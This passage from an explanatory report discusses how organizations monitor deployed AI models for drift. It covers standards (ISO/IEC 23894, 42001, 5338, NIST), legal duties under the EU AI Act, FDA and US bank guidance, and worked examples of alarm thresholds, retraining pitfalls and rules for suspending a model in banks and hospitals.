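Annex C relates risk management to the stages of a system's life. While a system is in operation, the organization should adjust its risk criteria, assessments and treatment plans as results come in. The annex suggests that the organization keep a catalogue of monitoring techniques that it knows or has used. It describes some reviews as regular or continual but doesn't specify how many days, months or cases should pass between them.

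### A monitoring plan for one model

The bank in the stress testing section checks 50 random payments a day, and its fraud model is normally wrong on 10% of them. The table turns the guidance into a plan for this model and shows which parts the bank can take from ISO/IEC 23894 and which it has to supply itself. Clause numbers refer to that standard.

| Entry | The bank's plan | From the standard | From the bank |
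|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Keep the error rate below 15% | Robustness as a general objective (Annex A) | The error measure and the limit |
| Risk source | Fraudsters change their methods, or a data feed fails | General categories (Annex B) | The specific changes |
| Indicator | Errors among the checked payments, and the share of missing inputs | Advice to collect information after deployment (6.7) | Both indicators |
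| Threshold | 47 errors in 350 payments, or twice the usual share of missing inputs | Factors to consider when setting risk criteria (6.3.4) | Both numbers |
| Interval | Weekly for errors, daily for missing inputs | No figure | Both intervals |
| Owner | The head of fraud analysis | Advice to identify people with the authority and responsibility to deal with AI risks (5.4.3) | The person |
| Response | Check the data feed within a day, then review suspicious payments by hand until the cause is clear | Seven general options (6.5.2) | The actions and deadlines |
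| Record | Date, model version, error count, cause and decision | A minimum list (6.7) | The model version and the alarm details |

Suppose investigators find 52 errors one week. The head of fraud analysis first checks the number of missing inputs, which is normal, so a failed feed is unlikely. The investigators then find that many of the errors involve a new kind of fraud. The bank reviews payments of that kind by hand while it retrains the model. It records the episode and reconsiders whether the risk it had accepted is still acceptable, following clause 6.7.

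To answer that question, the bank needs to know how much harm can occur under the plan before an alarm. If the model scores 1,000 payments a day and the weekly rule takes an average of nine days to detect a rise in the error rate to 15%, the model will make about 450 extra errors before the alarm. ISO/IEC 23894 does not set a limit, so the bank's managers have to decide whether they can accept that number.

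A far weaker plan could follow the same guidance. Suppose the bank checked 50 payments only once a quarter and raised an alarm at 12 errors. With daily checks, that rule needed about 16 checks on average to detect a rise to 15%, which would take nearly four years at one check a quarter. The weaker plan would still have an objective, a risk source, an indicator, a threshold, an interval, an owner, a response and a record. An organization can use the standard as a reminder of what to decide, but someone with statistical knowledge still has to judge whether the numbers make sense.

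### ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 5338 and the NIST framework

Three related frameworks deal with monitoring more directly, though none of them supplies the missing numbers either.

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI as a whole, and an outside auditor can certify that the organization meets them. Its main clauses cover planning, operation, performance evaluation and improvement, with internal audits and corrective action when something falls short. The organization has to decide what to measure, how and when. Under a control in an annex, it also documents how it will operate, monitor, repair, update and support each system. The accompanying guidance covers a case that the reasons under "Dynamic" leave out, which is that concept drift or data drift can change the performance of a model that does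 not learn in use. According to the guidance, monitoring can show when to retrain such a model.

A certificate is evidence that the organization has a working management process, not that a monitor would detect a particular rise in errors. An auditor could confirm that the bank runs its quarterly check on schedule and corrects any problems found, but would have to question the choice of interval to notice that the check finds almost nothing. The two ISO/IEC standards can be used together. A summary of CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, a draft European adoption, recommends ISO/IEC 23894 as a source of methods for identifying and reducing risks.

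ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), or ISO/IEC 5338, describes how to build and run an AI system. It builds on standards for ordinary software and adds processes specific to AI. One of these is continuous validation, in which the operator keeps checking that a deployed model still performs acceptably. Ordinary software needs this less, since a program that calculates loan repayments stays correct until someone changes the program or the rules. A model that predicts default can become inaccurate even if nobody changes the model or the rules. Including continuous validation in the standard gives engineers a reason to budget for it after launch.

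The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Version 1.0 groups its recommended outcomes under four functions, called GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE. Three outcomes are especially relevant to drift:

- **GOVERN 1.5** covers the risk-management process. The organization plans continuing monitoring and periodic review of that process, assigns responsibilities and, as NIST's wording makes explicit, determines how often to carry out the review.
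- **MEASURE 2.4** covers the system. The organization monitors how the AI system and its components function and behave in production.
- **MANAGE 4.1** covers the response. The organization carries out a monitoring plan that includes feedback from users, ways to appeal or override decisions, incident response, recovery and retirement of the system.

In the bank's plan, the weekly error count serves MEASURE 2.4, the manual review serves MANAGE 4.1, and an annual review of the whole plan would serve GOVERN 1.5. When NIST matched its framework with ISO/IEC 23894, it placed clause 6.6 under both MEASURE and MANAGE. NIST's separate outcomes make it harder to mistake a paperwork review for a check on the model, or to plan a measurement without planning a response.

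| Framework | Type of document | What it adds on monitoring | What it leaves to the organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on AI risk | Reassessment of risks using information from deployment | Metrics, thresholds and intervals |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements that an auditor can certify | Documented monitoring, audits and corrective action | Metrics, thresholds and intervals |
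| ISO/IEC 5338 | Description of life-cycle processes | Continuous validation after deployment | Metrics, thresholds and intervals |
| NIST framework | Voluntary list of outcomes | Separate outcomes for process, system and response | Metrics, thresholds and intervals |

### What practitioners told NIST

People who try to monitor AI systems report that they need more specific help. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected their views for the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments by type of monitoring and kind of difficulty.

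Participants reported a lack of trusted guidelines and standards for every type of monitoring. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said. Others did not know where to find monitoring tools that someone had already assessed, or what to do once a monitor had detected an anomaly.

Participants' difficulties in checking whether a system still works as intended closely match those in earlier sections. They struggled to detect drift, and one asked how to tell when a model "becomes stale". They needed baselines, as well as thresholds that would trigger a review or correction. They also lacked high-quality correct answers to compare outputs with, and found it burdensome to track performance over long periods.

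The report is good evidence that these problems are widespread among the people consulted, but not of how common they are elsewhere. It counts comments by broad category and does not estimate what share of organizations has each problem. It mainly covers generative AI, where correct answers are often harder to define than in lending or fraud detection, so a bank with a conventional model may find it easier to set baselines. The experts were also willing to attend a workshop on monitoring, so they may know more about its difficulties than most operators do.

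A shortage of guidelines is also different from a shortage of methods. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that useful research may go unnoticed because it uses different terms. For a conventional model whose labels arrive promptly, an operator may mainly need help choosing among existing methods. When labels arrive late or never, guidelines are not enough, because inputs alone cannot reveal every kind of concept drift.

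### Flexible guidance or minimum tests

Standards writers could respond by setting some of the numbers themselves. The best argument against this is that suitable numbers vary greatly between systems. For example, requiring a population stability index threshold of 0.2 everywhere would give operators with small batches more false alarms than they could handle. A weekly accuracy check suits the bank but not the lender, whose labels take months to arrive.

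Fixed rules can also become outdated or encourage the wrong behavior. Rao and colleagues quote Manheim and colleagues' warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Workshop participants raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once it becomes a target. For example, an operator judged on its number of alarms could reduce them by raising the alarm threshold.

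A drawback of flexible guidance is that it requires the most judgement from organizations that may have the least expertise. Participants said they had difficulty hiring qualified staff, and one warned that organizations without enough AI experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident. Some also saw little commercial reason to monitor, since customers may not want to pay for it. An organization under that pressure can choose the quarterly check and still describe its monitoring as consistent with ISO/IEC 23894. Differences in monitoring also make it harder to build shared tools or compare operators. One participant complained that common monitoring software could not be developed because metrics were calculated inconsistently.

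A compromise would be to standardize the test of the monitor and leave the threshold to the operator. Each organization would state the smallest rise in expected loss that it considers harmful, insert a rise of that size into recorded data, and report how its monitor performed. For a rise to 15%, the bank's two plans would give these results:

| Plan | False alarms per year | Average delay | Missed after 14 days |
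|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, alarm at 47 errors in 350 | 1.2 | 9 days | 11% |
| Quarterly, alarm at 12 errors in 50 | About 0.01 | Nearly 4 years | 99% |

The quarterly plan looks better if the bank reports only false alarms, but the other two columns show its weaknesses. Such a test would work for any detector and batch size, and would still apply if better methods were invented. None of the four frameworks requires such a test, but a bank could use one to follow the advice in clause 6.5.3 to verify that a treatment works.

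The compromise has weaknesses. An operator could set a generous tolerance or insert a change that its monitor detects easily, unless an industry body specified some of the changes. Inserted changes can also be milder than real ones, as Stammel and colleagues found with simple alterations to mammograms. A small clinic might have too few labelled cases to run the test, but it would learn from trying that its monitor could not reliably detect the harm it was meant to catch.

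## Legal duties to monitor, and who acts on an alarm

ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework are not legally binding. Binding rules on monitoring vary by sector and country. As of December 2026, none of the three sets of rules described here specifies a threshold for drift.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. A deployer is an organization that uses the system in its work. High-risk systems include some medical devices and systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. That list includes scoring individuals' creditworthiness, so the lender's model would usually be high-risk. The same entry exempts fraud detection, so the bank's fraud model would not be.

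Article 72 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, obliges a provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to tell whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness. This implies a need to detect drift, though the article does not mention it. The provider has to declare a level of accuracy in the instructions for use, and could hardly show that a model still reached that level without comparing recent results with it. The article leaves the provider to choose the metric, threshold and interval.

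Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental-rights law. They have 2 to 15 days to notify the authorities, depending on the incident's type and severity (Jones Walker, 2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this as an early warning system for the authorities. A report may help them prevent harm to other people, but it is made only after someone has already been harmed. Drift alone is not reportable, however large. The deadline also runs from the day someone becomes aware of the incident, so it never starts if the incident goes unnoticed. Article 72 partly closes this gap by requiring providers to look for problems.

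The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules in Chapter III of the Act to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reads the delay as limited to Chapter III. On that reading, the monitoring duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

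Two provisions, however, make it doubtful that any provider yet has an enforceable duty to monitor under Article 72. The article that defines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act. And under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

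The exemption for older systems could also discourage maintenance. A lender whose model has drifted may hesitate to redesign it in 2028 if doing so would make the whole Act apply to it. The amending regulation does not settle whether retraining the same design on new data counts as a significant change.

The Commission was due to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply, to publish guidance with a voluntary template. The European Parliament and Council say that making the template voluntary gives providers more flexibility.

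European standards bodies are also writing a risk-management standard for the Act, prEN 18228, although they have already adopted ISO/IEC 23894. The existing standard covers risks to an organization's own objectives. The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under ISO/IEC 23894, a lender could accept the risk of wrongly rejecting a few good applicants because it loses little money by doing so, but under the Act it would also have to consider how the rejection affects the applicant.

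The two documents also have different legal effects. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a European standard written for the Act, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Following guidance such as ISO/IEC 23894 does not create that presumption. Delays in preparing the European standards were one reason the high-risk rules were postponed.

### Medical devices in the United States

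The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that qualifies as a medical device. A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining can be such a change. This slows the response to drift, because the manufacturer may know how to fix a model months before it is allowed to release the fix.

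In 2022 Congress allowed medical device manufacturers to get future changes authorized in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what the risks are. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review. For example, the maker of a model that reads chest X-rays could plan to retrain it for new scanners and release each version only if its AUROC is at least 0.85 on images from the new scanner.

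These plans are optional. The FDA's final December 2024 guidance on them recommends that manufacturers explain how they will monitor a device after an update. Such commitments can bind a device's maker, but no general FDA rule requires every AI device to have a drift detector. Manufacturers must report device-related deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, usually within 30 days. Hospitals must report such deaths and injuries within 10 working days. As with Article 73, these reporting duties mostly begin after something has gone wrong, and someone first has to suspect the device.

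In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its questions covered metrics, sources of data, and what should trigger a response when performance declines. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The request created no new duties, and it suggests that the FDA had not yet settled these questions.

### US banks

A Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on banks' models for 15 years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued the same text.

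The new guidance describes drift monitoring without using the term. Banks should evaluate whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, market conditions or the relevance of the data change. They should compare predictions with real outcomes and consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model that persistently misses the bank's own performance thresholds. How often they monitor a model depends on the model, the availability of new data and how much the bank relies on the results.

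None of this is compulsory. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance. But the Federal Reserve adds in a footnote that supervisors may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. Supervisors could therefore act against a bank that ignored a failing credit model if this had such consequences, but not merely because the bank had failed to monitor the model.

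The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. So it covers the lender's default model but not a chatbot that answers borrowers' questions. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the agencies' request for information on banks' use of such systems as planned.

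| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Is drift detection required? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main requirements postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Implied, with the method left open |
| FDA rules on AI devices | In force | Left open, but a device's own authorization can require monitoring |
| US bank guidance | In effect since April 2026, not enforceable | Recommended in substance, not required |

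### From an alarm to a decision

The law rarely settles what an operator should do on the morning after an alarm. A sensible order is:

1. **Confirm the data.** Check for missing fields, late feeds, duplicated records and a changed model version. Save the records and a copy of the model before anyone alters them.
2. **Limit the harm.** If the possible errors are serious, have people review the affected decisions while the investigation continues.
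3. **Find the cause.** Compare results by group, site and date, ask staff what has changed, and label a random sample of recent cases.
4. **Choose a response, then test it** on cases that played no part in developing it.

Both staff and the monitor should be able to start this process. Davis and colleagues point out that users may notice a tool is failing before any measure of accuracy shows it, or find that an accurate tool is no longer useful.

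The choice of response depends mainly on the cause.

| Response | When it is right | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data or software | A feed or table join has failed | The records are correct and the world has changed |
| Recalibrate | Predicted risks are too high, too low or too extreme, but the model still ranks cases well | The ranking has deteriorated |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and there are enough reliable labels from after the change | Labels are scarce, corrupted or altered by the model's own influence |
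| Roll back to an earlier version | A new version or setting caused the decline | The world has changed, so the old version would do no better |
| Suspend | The model now does worse than the available alternative | The alternative is worse still |

Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its probabilities. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, to recent outcomes:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

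Recalibration could have corrected the overly extreme predictions of System A, the intensive-care model in Kopanitsa's study. It keeps patients in the same order as long as b is positive, so it cannot restore a lost AUROC and would have done little for System D.

Retraining can repair more, but it needs more data. Davis and colleagues warn that it discards what the old model had learned, can overfit a small recent sample, and may do no better than recalibration. Small hospitals are most exposed to these problems. Statistical procedures for choosing among updates test for significant improvement, not whether the updated model is good enough to use. If no update is good enough, the operator has to suspend the model or limit it to the cases it still handles well.

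### Why automatic retraining can backfire

Some operators retrain the model automatically when an alarm goes off, which skips the first three steps. If the music-streaming service retrained its model on the false zeros from the failed table join, the model would learn that inactivity is a weak sign of leaving. Even after engineers repaired the join, the model would keep underestimating how likely subscribers who really had stopped listening were to leave.

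A model's success can also corrupt the data used to retrain it. In the earlier example, 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a complication, and treatment would halve that risk. Doctors trust the model and treat 80 of them, so 24 complications occur. A model retrained on these outcomes, with no record of who received treatment, would estimate the risk at 24%. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, they would treat none of the next 100 such patients, and 40 complications would occur. Retraining on those outcomes would raise the prediction to 40% again, and the cycle could repeat. After each retraining, the model's average prediction would exactly match the complication rate in its latest data.

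Davis and colleagues describe this as updating away useful signals, and in 2022 they called for new methods that could withstand it. It helps to record treatments and, where ethical, to collect some outcomes that the model's advice did not influence. For high-risk systems that keep learning in use, the AI Act requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address such feedback loops.

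Retraining can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An automatic update could make such a change before the provider has informed them.

Automatic retraining is safer when labels arrive quickly and the model's output barely affects them, as with a forecast of tomorrow's temperature. Even then, the operator should keep the old version and release the new one only if it performs better on recent data not used in training.

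### Who knows what when a vendor supplies the model

The investigation gets harder when one company builds the model and another uses it, because each holds information that the other needs.

| Information | Vendor | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, code and original test results | Has it | Often lacks it |
| Date and content of model updates | Has it | Knows only what the vendor announces |
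| Local inputs and changes in procedure | Knows only what the customer shares | Has it |
| Real outcomes | Knows only what the customer shares | Has them, after the label delay |
| Similar failures at other customers | May have reports | Usually lacks them |

A hospital knows when its laboratory switches to a new blood test but may not know that the model relies on the old one. The vendor knows about that reliance but not about the switch, so either could miss the problem while doing its job properly.

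US guidance leaves banks responsible for monitoring the models they buy. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but still recommends that the bank monitor the model and analyse its outcomes. The AI Act divides the work between providers and deployers. Article 72 makes the provider responsible for the monitoring system, which may draw on data from deployers. Article 26, one of the postponed provisions, requires deployers to monitor the AI system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months.

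A customer that detects drift may be unable to fix it. According to Davis and colleagues, some licences forbid local recalibration or retraining, and poor documentation can make either impractical. Hospitals have had to switch off proprietary tools after finding drift. Some owners update their models regularly. The American College of Surgeons updated its surgical risk models about twice a year and described the changes in a banner on its calculator, but a national update may not correct a local problem.

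Customers have the most leverage before they sign a contract. The contract can require the vendor to give notice of every new version, provide a summary of the reference data, let the customer recalibrate the model, and respond to an alarm by a deadline. It should also let the customer stop using the model without penalty while an alarm is unresolved.

### The "responsibility vacuum" in hospitals

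Even when a hospital has the information and the right to act, it may have nobody whose job is to act. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, 19 of them based in the United States. Ten worked in clinical informatics, five in AI law or ethics, three in computer science and three as clinicians.

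Nearly all the interviewees mentioned drift or problems caused by poor data and modelling choices, so ignorance of the risk does not explain the lack of monitoring. Yet the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI, even at large academic hospitals. One chief medical informatics officer said the hospital had monitored nothing five years earlier and had then started with yearly checks. Another interviewee described a laboratory computer system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. That system was not an AI model, but any model that used its results would have received bad inputs throughout that period.

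When people were asked who should monitor models, they tended to name someone else. A machine-learning researcher didn't think it was a researcher's job and thought hospital IT teams were too overwhelmed to do it. Another computer scientist agreed that IT departments were "just too busy keeping the lights on". A legal expert objected to relying on doctors to catch the errors, comparing it to sending every player off a soccer field except the goalkeeper. Staff turnover added to the problem because the engineers who understood a model often left for better-paid jobs.

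Owens and colleagues go further and argue that hospitals benefit from not detecting harm, because they may then escape liability for it. The interviews are weaker evidence for this. They show that people know about the problems and feel pressure to adopt AI quickly to avoid being left behind. But a shortage of money and staff would produce the same neglect, and the study did not examine how hospital leaders made their decisions.

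The sample is small, and the researchers found participants partly through personal contacts and referrals. All 21 also do some academic research, so small community hospitals are probably underrepresented. Monitoring there may well be worse. One interviewee worried that a model could work at a large academic center and then fail unnoticed at a community clinic in southern Idaho.

The most concrete remedy an interviewee proposed comes from laboratory regulation. American hospital laboratories must validate tests locally, even those the FDA has approved, and must appoint a director who is responsible for the results. The director can delegate the work, but inspectors still know whom to ask. A hospital could give someone the same responsibility for AI without waiting for a law.

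### Alarm fatigue and stop rules

A person named to handle alarms can still be overwhelmed by them. Alerts about patients are not drift alarms, but they give some idea of the danger. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning score at two Duke University hospitals that generated about 175,000 alerts. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and the score had no measurable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. A sepsis model in San Diego produced 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, and staff acknowledged nearly all of them promptly. The two tools differed in many other ways, so the number of alerts may explain only part of the contrast.

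Drift alarms can accumulate in the same way. Suppose a hospital has 20 models that analyze medical images, with three monitors on each, and every monitor raises 1.2 false alarms a year. That makes 72 false alarms a year. If a quarter of the models undergo a harmful change each year and each change triggers one alarm, only 5 of the 77 alarms are real.

An alarm is a reason for the hospital to investigate, but suspending a model makes sense only once it is probably worse than the alternative. Suppose each model normally errs on 10% of cases, a harmful change doubles that to 20%, and doctors working without the model err on 15%. Suspending a damaged model then prevents 5 errors per 100 cases, and suspending a sound one causes 5, so suspension is justified when the chance of a real change is above 50%. With 72 false alarms for every 5 real ones, suspending at every alarm would cause about 14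 errors for each one it prevented. The hospital therefore needs different thresholds for raising an alarm and for suspending a model.

After an alarm, reviewers could quickly gather the missing evidence by re-examining 100 random recent cases that played no part in triggering it. The hospital could then suspend the model if it got at least 16 of them wrong. This rule would stop 87% of the damaged models but only 4% of the sound ones. Over a year, it would lead to about four justified suspensions and three unnecessary ones.

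How likely a real change must be to justify suspending the model depends on how well doctors perform without it. If doctors alone erred on only 11% of cases, suspension would add few errors, and a 10% chance of a real change would be enough to justify it. Where a single error could be catastrophic, the hospital might suspend the model before investigating.

The hospital should agree on such a rule before it deploys the model, because during an incident the team that built the model may want to wait for more data, and the department that depends on it may not want to stop using it. The rule should be in writing and state who can suspend the model without asking a committee, how soon the check must be finished, and what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. It should also say what staff will do without the model and what test the model must pass before they use it again.
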